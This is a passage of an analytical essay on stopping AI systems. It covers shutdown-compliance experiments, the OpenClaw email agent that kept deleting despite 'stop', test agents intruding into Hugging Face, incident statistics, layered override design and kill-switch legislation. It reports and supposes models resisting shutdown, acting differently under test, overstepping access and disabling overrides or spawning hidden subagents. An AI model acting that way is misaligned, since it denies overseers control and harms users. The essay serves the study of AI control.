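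Chen and colleagues measured how far a model's actions can diverge from its judgements. When they described a risky action to GPT-4.1 and asked whether it was ethical, the model approved it in 3.25% of cases. Given a choice between the risky action and a safe one, it picked the risky one in 13.5%. When it had to act in a detailed scenario with working tools, it did something risky in 20%. A model that says it would accept shutdown is presumably more likely to comply than one that says the opposite, so the statement is still some evidence, but these figures suggest discounting it heavily.

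Even the more realistic tests do not establish a full shutdown. Biyani and colleagues count a reply of "terminate" as compliance, but note that it does not show that any process has permanently ended. On the file server, the model could reply "terminate" while a deletion job it had scheduled an hour earlier kept running.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of non-compliant runs, and in 89% of the few non-compliant runs that remained after it was told to comply. Some apparent resistance may therefore be an attempt to solve what the model takes to be the real problem. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench,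 but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 the same models gave transcripts of real use. The 1.4% rate on SWE-chat is therefore probably the best guide to ordinary coding work, though it provides little evidence about other kinds of task.

Biyani and colleagues' tests all begin after the shutdown request has arrived. They acknowledge that an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would score as fully compliant. The tests also cover only goals given to the model in its instructions. The Palisade experiments came closer to testing interference because the models could reach the shutdown mechanism, but those models acted only after a warning. Neither experiment would detect a file-server agent that had deleted its "halt" flag before any request or warning.

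## Whether stops imposed from outside work on deployed systems

Tests of language models show whether a model complies when told to stop. Whether a deployed system stops also depends on which parts of it people can reach, how soon they notice a problem, and whether anyone has the authority to act. In 2026, the one well-documented attempt to stop a running AI system by typing "stop" failed. People did stop running systems by ending processes on a computer, closing access to a model, and locking agents out of the machines they had entered.

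### An email agent that kept deleting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, asked an agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent ran on a Mac mini through OpenClaw, an open-source host program. She told it to do nothing until she approved, but it began deleting messages.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced Yue's post and described her screenshot. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and do nothing, and finally, in capitals, to stop. The agent kept issuing delete commands. Yue could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* includes a later message in which she told the agent that it had not stopped until she "killed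 all the processes on the host".

Yue attributes the loss of her original instruction to compaction, the host program's shortening of a long session's record. Compaction is needed because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Her instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the shortened record left the instruction out. If she is right, the model could no longer read the instruction, so it did not disobey it. An approval rule in the host program would have survived, because compaction changes only the text that the model receives.

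Nobody has explained why her later messages had no effect. They may have waited in a queue while commands ran, as messages to Claude Code do, or the model may have read them and continued anyway. In either case, a host program that treated "stop" as a command to itself would have stopped the agent.

From her phone, Yue could reach the agent only by sending it text. Ending the processes counted as control under the working test, because it would have halted the agent whatever policy it was following, but she had to get to the machine in person to do it. Revoking the agent's access to the mail account would probably have stopped the deletions too, and mail services often let people do that from a phone.

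The evidence is Yue's account and her screenshot, and reports of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an automatically generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. The agent later apologised and promised that it would not happen again. Unless the host program stores that promise somewhere safe from compaction, it can be lost as easily as the earlier instruction.

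### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small group working on cyber-defence. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order came at 5:21 pm Eastern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it withdrew both models from everyone.

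That evening, Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. At 9:57 pm Eastern, the model answered normally. At 9:59, the script received an error message with a notice that Fable 5 was unavailable and a recommendation to use another model. The stop cut off customer access, so it did not require the model to do anything.

Willison lost access within about a minute, but this happened four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. His log covers only one user, and others may have lost access earlier or later. Still, most of the delay seems to have come before anyone operated the switch.

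The stop was also much broader than the order. The government wanted to exclude foreign nationals, but the available control could not separate them from other users, so a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people went offline. A stop channel can be only as selective as the information it acts on, while a typed instruction can make any distinction that language can express.

Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. The government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that the power to block unsafe deployments should rest on a transparent statutory process. The parties disagreed about who should have the authority to stop the models, what evidence was enough, and whose judgement of the model's safety should prevail. Perez observes that nobody doubted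 the models could technically be stopped.

Restarting the models took longer than stopping them. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

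Conditions for this stop were unusually good because one company controlled access to the model, knew exactly which model to withdraw, and had another to offer in its place. The case provides little evidence about stopping an agent whose operator is unknown.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents of unknown origin entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff closed the entry point, removed the intruders' foothold, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the credentials involved. None of this required sending the agents an instruction or knowing which model they ran on.

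Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, still without knowing the source of the campaign. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source and said the agents had come from its internal tests of cyber capabilities. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, estimates that the campaign lasted about four and a half days and involved some 17,600 actions.

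Hugging Face could end the agents' activity on its own systems by revoking credentials and rebuilding machines, but it could not stop the agents themselves, which had started on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models had also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, where Hugging Face could not intervene.

Because Hugging Face did not know the source, it also could not use the method that worked for Fable 5. A company that serves a model can cut off a customer, but Hugging Face did not know which company to call. It could not even tell whether the agents used a hosted model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run.

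The safeguards on commercial models also hindered Hugging Face's response to the attack. They blocked its requests for analysis because the requests contained real attack material, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. The agents had spread through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

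| Attempt | Route | Effect | Beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue types "stop" | Instruction | None visible | The running deletions |
| Yue ends the processes on the Mac mini | Host program | The agent halts | Messages already deleted |
| Anthropic disables both models | Access | All users lose both models | Anything the models had already produced |
| Hugging Face revokes credentials and rebuilds machines | Access and host machines | The intrusion there ends | The agents' processes at OpenAI |

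Nobody had to cut the power in any of these cases. Cutting it would have stopped Yue's agent, but Hugging Face could have unplugged only its own machines.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

The forum post *Can't we just unplug it?* grew out of a meeting at which British foreign-policy officials asked its author that question. It lists six properties that make a system harder to shut down: speed, going unnoticed, robustness, people's dependence on it, the means to defend itself, and the ability to spread. A system needs only one of these, to a sufficient degree, to be hard to shut down.

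Speed matters because harm accumulates until the stop takes effect. If an agent does damage at a rate r, the total is

D = r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose the file-server agent deletes 200 files a minute, and the operator takes five minutes to notice, one to decide, and four to reach the machine. The agent deletes 2,000 files in those ten minutes. An instant switch on the operator's desk would save 800 of them, while limiting the agent to 20 deletions a minute would save 1,800 even with the slow switch. According to the forum post, too, faster shutdown mechanisms are a minor help, and anticipating problems and building cautiously matter more.

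Harm can also go unnoticed because each step looks reasonable. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged 94.7% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. This is encouraging, but an agent may take 3.7 steps in a few seconds, so often only an automatic stop could act on the warning in time.

Engineers deliberately make systems robust. They try to avoid any single point of failure and plan for someone pulling the power supply from some of their machines. A service that survives an accidental power cut will also survive a deliberate one, unless its designers include a way to stop all of it at once.

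A system is harder to stop when there are many copies of it. If an operator has a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 copies, and the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping them all is only about 37%. If a surviving copy can start new ones, stopping the other 99 achieves little. People also copy models. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it controlled access to the model, but nobody could withdraw GLM-5.2 from everyone who has downloaded it. Petrie's chip licences would apply to the hardware regardless of who held the copy, but they depend on chips that nobody has built yet.

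Stopping a system that people depend on can do harm even when the stop works. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, and the population would have no other supply for days. People who rely on a system also have a reason to oppose shutting it down, so it is unclear who "we" are in "can't we just unplug it?" The post's author expected the earliest difficulties to come from dependence, including emotional attachment to AI companions.

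According to the post, there is no obvious technical remedy for systems that can defend themselves through cyberattacks, propaganda or legal protection. The post lists possibilities and doesn't estimate how often any of these properties has prevented a shutdown.

### How often people stop harmful systems

Perez looked for such evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his categories and classified the other 1,400. He then removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80%.

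This doesn't mean that 972 attempts to stop a system failed. Many harms were over before anyone could have acted, such as a fatal crash in 2016 involving Tesla's Autopilot. Perez also doesn't count withdrawing a system after the harm is done as a stop. When a security robot at a shopping mall hit a small child, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as one without a stop.

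The 241 stops came about in five ways:

- a company or other private body withdrew the system (76);
- a government agency ordered a halt (58);
- a court ordered one (41);
- a platform or cloud provider cut the system off (34);
- a technical cut-off inside the system worked in real time (32).

Perez infers that institutions, rather than switches, usually stop harmful systems. The categories overstate this contrast, because most of them record who decided to stop the system and only the last records a mechanism inside it. An agency that orders a halt still needs someone with a working means of carrying it out. The Fable 5 withdrawal, for example, began with a government order and took effect through Anthropic's control of access.

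Perez judged that a stop would have been feasible, at least in principle, in every incident. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have used an existing one but did not. He divided the other 632 into cases that lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop and cases that lacked the technology.

| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking technology |
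|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 467 | 71 | 13% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 42% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 86% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 20% |

COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Courts could have stopped using it, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it. In the agentic cases, the technology to stop the system was usually missing. But Perez's definition of "agentic" includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and only six of the 30 agentic cases without the technology involved software agents. The table is therefore weak evidence about systems like Yue's.

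People stopped agentic systems in 32% of incidents and non-agentic tools in 18%. Perez can't say whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. He found only two incidents in which a system seemed to resist being stopped. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political claim into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Both are loose examples of resistance, since a system can fail to respond to a correction without tending to avoid correction.

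The law does little to supply the missing authority. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar on high-risk systems, but gives no public authority the power to use it.

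### What two language models can establish

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify all 1,400 incidents. Each followed rules he had written beforehand, without access to the other's answers. He then settled disagreements by a fixed procedure and decided the hard cases himself.

The models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80% of the retained incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, especially since most incidents have the same answer, "no stop". Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

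κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Perez reports a κ of 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that raters would have agreed by chance in about 63% of cases. For feasibility, κ was 0.32. Perez notes that kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates, but 60% agreement on feasibility is low for a judgement on which so much of the argument depends.

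Both models can make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or important, and changed the answer for five. The sample is too small and selective to give an overall error rate.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is less certain than the 80% figure. Perez has no measure of how often the models agreed on it. He also classified harms from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as cases of missing authority, although he accepts that reliable screening for such content isn't technically feasible. Giving that limitation more weight would move many cases into the missing technology category. He did not include the breakdown by type of system in his preregistered hypotheses.

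The 80% figure is more robust. It changes little when Perez uses only incidents on which the models agreed, and it would rise to about 86% if the disputed cases were settled the other way. The bigger uncertainty comes from the database, which depends on public reports. Stops that quietly prevent harm seldom make the news, so the true rate of successful stops is probably higher. The sample also predates the Fable 5 withdrawal and the Hugging Face intrusion, and the database had no entry for Yue's agent until June.

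### Stops that nobody uses

In the 340 incidents where people left an available stop unused, better equipment alone might not have helped. Perez describes a clear example outside AI, a fatal escalator accident near Boston in which the hazard was visible and anyone was allowed to press the stop button. A man fell shortly before five in the morning, and riders passed him on the adjacent stairs. Two were willing to help and pulled at him briefly before moving on, but no rider pressed the button. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

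Trained professionals can also fail to use a stop. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. A person supervising an AI agent faces some of the same difficulties and often has less evidence of a problem, since the harm may appear as a line in a log. Attention fades when a process rarely needs intervention, and people tend to trust a machine that is usually right.

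A stop that is easier to use is also easier to misuse. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons for fear of pranks, and put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled. An AI agent that anyone can stop is open to sabotage, as the impostor's shutdown order showed. But strict limits on who can stop an agent can exclude the only person present. Perez imagines an agent letting a connected oven overheat while a child without an account is home alone.

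Boston's transit authority responded to the death with a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time someone stopped it within about two minutes. The authority had informed riders about the button without changing how it worked, though one rescue can't show that the campaign made the difference.

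## How to divide the work between obedience and override

In a forum post, Aslund and Carey imagine an agent that can neither press its own shutdown button nor influence, even indirectly, whether anyone else presses it. They ask what would remain of the problem of corrigibility. A designer needs to know because protecting the button would not solve whatever remains.

The five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button provide one answer. Two of them forbid the agent an incentive to prevent or cause a press, and they hardly matter if it can do neither. Three are left:

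- the agent shuts down when someone presses the button;
- the subagents and successors it builds shut down too;
- it does its normal work well in the meantime.

Getting a system to shut down when someone presses the stop button remains a problem because the signal can arrive intact and still have no effect. This is the easiest task to assign to an override, which halts the system whatever the agent decides.

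Subagents remain a problem because protecting a shutdown button doesn't protect what it is connected to. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, describes an agent that pursues one utility function until someone presses a button that swaps in another. If the agent can edit its own source code, it will by default delete the code that makes the swap, because the second function is bad by the standards of the first. Pressing the button would then do nothing. An override can cover the subagents its designer knows about, but there may be others that only the agent knows about.

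Usefulness limits both methods. A host program that refused every action would be perfectly safe and would clear no files.

The list also doesn't cover the state in which the agent leaves things. Carey and Everitt's condition of caution does, by requiring that shutting down do no net harm. An override can end the agent's process at any moment, but it can't ensure that stopping then meets this condition.

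Designers can't yet rely on the agent to do its part either. Carey and Everitt reviewed the main proposals in 2023 and found none that met all of Soares and colleagues' criteria. Utility indifference gives the agent no reason to make sure it receives the correct instruction, and causal indifference gives it no reason to keep people properly informed.

### Four layers on the file server

The file-deletion agent can have a single stop button that starts several measures in sequence. The times below are illustrative.

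| Time after the press | Measure | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The host program refuses new deletions | The host program and its list of blocked actions |
| 0 seconds | The agent receives a message to finish or undo what it has half done, then stop | The agent's policy |
| 10 seconds | The host program ends the agent's process, and the file server revokes its credentials | The operating system and the login system |
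| 30 seconds, if files are still disappearing | The operator cuts the power | The switch, and the operator's choice of machine |

The message depends most on the agent, which has to read it, believe it is genuine and choose to comply rather than finish first. But the agent can use knowledge that no outside mechanism has. It may know that it has moved half of a folder, or that it scheduled another deletion job an hour ago. To test the message, engineers should switch off the other measures, send it at many points in a job, and count the commands the agent still runs and the folders it leaves half moved. Reading the agent's replies isn't enough, because an agent can promise to stop and keep deleting.

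After the stop button is pressed, the host program can refuse actions without the agent's cooperation, provided the agent has not already rewritten the rules. This stops every forbidden action that passes through the host program, but not a job that the server's own scheduler is running. Refusing every action would also prevent the agent from tidying up, so the designer has to permit a few, such as restoring a file. Each permitted action is a possible gap. For example, an agent could overwrite the current version of a contract by restoring an old one. Permitting a restore only where no file exists would close that gap.

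Testers can replace the model with a script, as described earlier, but the script should try different kinds of request as well as many of them, because repeating one kind doesn't test the others. It could call the delete command, run a short program that does the same thing, overwrite a file with an empty one, and move a folder to a place that the server clears every night.

Revoking the agent's credentials works even if the host program is broken, because the file server refuses the requests. It also stops a subagent on another machine if the subagent uses the same login. The weak point is often a session that is already open, because some servers check a credential when a session starts and then accept requests until the session expires. If sessions last 15 minutes and the agent deletes 200 files a minute, it could delete 3,000 files after the operator revoked its login. An agent with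 administrator rights may also have created a second account. Testers can check for these problems by starting deletions with the host program's refusal switched off, revoking the login, and recording when the last deletion succeeds. They should then repeat the test from another machine and from any account that the agent could have created.

A power cut depends on neither the agent nor any software. It stops everything on one machine, including useful work, but does not stop copies of the agent elsewhere. It can also fail when the power returns, because many servers restart automatically and relaunch whatever was running. Engineers can test for this on a duplicate server by cutting the power during heavy disk writes, restoring it, and then checking the disk for damage and seeing whether any deletions resume.

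Someone who worries about half-finished work would ask the agent to stop and use the override only if that fails, while someone who worries about a misbehaving agent would use it at once. The host program can address most of both concerns by refusing new deletions immediately while giving the agent time to close what it has open. This works only if the program can tell a deletion from a repair, which is easy for files but may be much harder for an agent that trades shares or controls machinery.

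Perez proposes that the law require a working means of stopping an agentic system at every point where someone could halt it. He would pair this duty with fallbacks in case the stop fails. He wants stops at every point because many actors share control of such systems, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running at another. The same problem can arise within a single company, where different teams may run the host program, the login system and the servers.

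### Why one test cannot stand in for the other

The more reliably the model obeys the stop message, the less evidence trials with it provide about the override, which acts only if the system hasn't halted by the ten-second deadline. Suppose engineers press the button 1,000 times with the real model, and the system halts within the time limit every time. If the model obeys the message in 99% of trials, the deadline mechanism is needed in only about ten. Ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a mechanism that fails up to 26% of the time.

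Trials that replace the model with a script avoid this problem, but they provide no evidence about whether the model obeys. Even with the real model, a fast override can hide disobedience. If the host program ends the process one second after someone presses stop, the log will look the same whether the model was about to comply or delete another folder. The operator would find out which only when the agent ran somewhere without the override.

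Testing the message and the override separately still doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates. Suppose the model ignores the message 1% of the time and the override fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, they happen together once in 10,000 presses. Now suppose that in half of the cases where the model would ignore the message, it has already disabled the override. The joint failure rate rises to about one in 200, 50 times as high. Independence is a poor assumption in the cases that matter most, because the policies most likely to ignore a stop are also the most likely to have interfered with the equipment.

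A third test has to cover the period before anyone presses the stop button. Testers could instruct a model to keep the deletions going by any means and give it an hour with the same access as the real agent before pressing the button. This measures what the agent could do to the channel, and engineers can repair any weakness it exposes. The test doesn't measure how often an agent would try without such an instruction, and a stronger model might find a route the test model missed.

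### Who may send the signal

Machine-safety standards and computer security disagree about who should be able to stop an agent. The standards call for an emergency stop within anyone's reach, while a system administrator would let only identified people issue a powerful command. Distinguishing instructions from overrides helps because a forged signal does different harm in each case. A forged instruction can persuade an agent to wipe its files or give away its access rights as it shuts down, whereas an unauthorized press of a button that only pauses the agent wastes time.

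It therefore makes sense to let anyone in the office pause the clean-up, but to require authentication for anything that deletes data, transfers rights or can't easily be reversed. The host program or another outside service should check the sender's identity, since a name in the model's text isn't proof of who sent the message. A colleague who disliked the clean-up could still abuse the pause button by pressing it every morning. Recording who pressed it is probably enough for a file server, but it would not be enough for an agent that runs a hospital's equipment, where a needless pause could injure someone.

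Authentication also doesn't establish that the sender knows when to stop the agent. Carey and Everitt point out that shutdown instructability is a joint property of an agent and a particular human. A database expert might notice trouble in an agent's log that the person on the night shift can't interpret, even if both hold valid keys. Carey and Everitt's approach also requires constant supervision, which may be impractical, so an override that stops the agent when nobody renews its permission is useful when no one is watching.

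### What has to stop, and in what state

On the file server, a safe state requires more than stopping the agent. In an earlier example, the host program moved files to a holding folder and erased them after an hour unless the operator intervened. If the operator ends the agent's process but forgets the timer, the host program will still erase the contracts when the hour is up. The safe state must therefore include a suspended timer, an intact holding folder and no half-moved files. Engineers have to write this list in advance, because whoever presses the stop button will not have time to work it out during an emergency.

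Subagents present a similar choice. One approach is to build agents that want their subagents to be stoppable. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* sets this as a goal for any AI that the agent designs from scratch. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a forum post, extends the requirement to the subagents' own subagents and adds that none of them should interfere with the button. The post offers a design for a toy problem much like Soares and colleagues', in the hope that other researchers will build on it.

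The alternative is to control how subagents are created. The host program could start each one, record it, and issue it a credential that expires with its parent's. Revoking the parent's credential would then stop the parent and all its subagents, even if they would ignore a stop command. This mechanism is easier to check than an agent's preferences, but it covers only subagents created through the host program. If the agent rents a server elsewhere and starts a copy there, the operator has no credential to revoke and may not know that the copy exists. An obedient agent would at least report the copy. An override is therefore the better choice for work within the designer's control, and obedience matters more as the agent gains ways to act outside that control.

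### Whether to tell the agent about the channel

An agent that knows about the stop button can prepare for a stop by working in small steps and keeping backups, and it is less likely to mistake a genuine stop for an attack. But the same knowledge allows a faulty agent to avoid the button. In Carey's game with a hard-coded stop, the faulty agent avoids the state where the button works because it knows it would have to obey there.

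Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking agent would press its own off-button if it became able to escape human control, and they treat this as a tripwire. Soares and colleagues' conditions rule this out because they forbid any incentive to cause a press. The disagreement is partly about whether a press should come from the agent, as with a tripwire, or reflect the operator's judgement, as with a stop button.

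Secrecy is a weak defence in either case. An agent that can read the server's files may find the host program's source code, its manual or an email about last month's test. It is safer to assume that the agent knows everything about the channel except the secret keys, and to make the channel strong enough to work anyway. The designer can then tell the agent about the channel openly, so that it can prepare for a shutdown. But the agent does not need to be able to edit the channel's rules or hold its keys.

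### Who may restart the system

A stop that the agent can reverse lasts only as long as the agent chooses. A message such as "stop until I tell you otherwise" leaves the restart to the agent, which has to remember the message and recognise the person who lifts it. An override can instead record the halt outside the agent and keep the process from starting until someone clears the record. The record must also prevent software that automatically relaunches failed programs from restarting the agent, since that software would otherwise treat the halt as a crash.

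A restarted agent may resume the behavior that led somebody to stop it. For example, it may read the record of its earlier session, find 900 folders still on its list, and go on deleting. The person who restarts it should therefore have to give it a new task, and should know why somebody stopped the old one. There is a good case for requiring more authority to restart than to stop, since a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. The exception is a system people depend on, where waiting for approval could do more harm than the original fault.

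Perez considers the return of Fable 5 a structured restart because access came back in stages and full release followed a new safeguard. He argues that current legal provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect restarts. None of the seven binding instruments he found fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

### What the law requires

Three legal texts show how legislators have handled the choice between obedience and override. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, in the wording Perez quotes, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or a "similar procedure", and that the system halt "in a safe state". A button suggests an override, but "similar procedure" is broad enough to include a command that the system has to process and obey. The wording doesn't require the stop to work regardless of the system's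 policy. A manufacturer could therefore probably argue that a reliably obedient agent complies, though a cautious manufacturer would also install an override. Perez notes that the requirement rarely comes with enough detail to settle what counts as safe or who may stop the system.

The AI Act is law, but these duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

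California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", a term the bill defined. This capability would belong to the developer and need not involve the model's consent, so the requirement is closer to an override than to a command. A developer that could shut down a model only by asking it to stop would have had trouble showing that it had the capability.

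The most detailed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules for large AI companies. They would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop a model's inference, which means stopping it from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
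- shut it down.

These are overrides, and none requires the model to do anything. The department would also have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This is closer to a plan for reaching a safe state than to a simple power to switch things off.

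The bill treats disobedience as evidence of danger. Sabotaging or interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction counts as a "covered incident", as does a model concealing its actions from a shutdown mechanism. After such an incident, the department could order the company to act. It is less clear whether a model that merely ignored a typed "stop" would qualify. The bill separately covers a model that pursues an unintended goal, such as one that defies instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting. It is doubtful whether this would cover an agent that deleted somebody's email.

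The emergency order is itself an instruction to a company, which could disobey it. The bill backs the order with fines of up to $20 million a day. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would have no direct access to developers' servers and no universal switch. After an order, the company would operate its own controls and confirm that it had done so, and officials could then check by audit or inspection. The bill doesn't itself require companies to test their shutdown capability beforehand, although the department could investigate them.

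A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and its operating data. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the department did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no conditions for restarting the model and does not specifically address subagents running on other companies' machines.

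| Text | Obedience or override | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Either, as long as the system can halt in a safe state | Law, with application postponed to December 2027 at the earliest |
| SB 1047, "full shutdown" | Override | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Override required; interference with a shutdown instruction can trigger an order | Before a House committee in late November 2026 |

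Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, a Democrat, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill might not have covered that breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents within structured tests and applies to systems that companies offer to others. It also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

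A separate Senate proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, also stalled in September when the Senate blocked his request to advance it by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Democrats will control the next Congress and may find some Republican support for AI legislation. But passing it will be difficult, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), partly because President Trump opposes measures that could hinder the industry. The accord that he and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September relies largely on voluntary measures such as safety audits.
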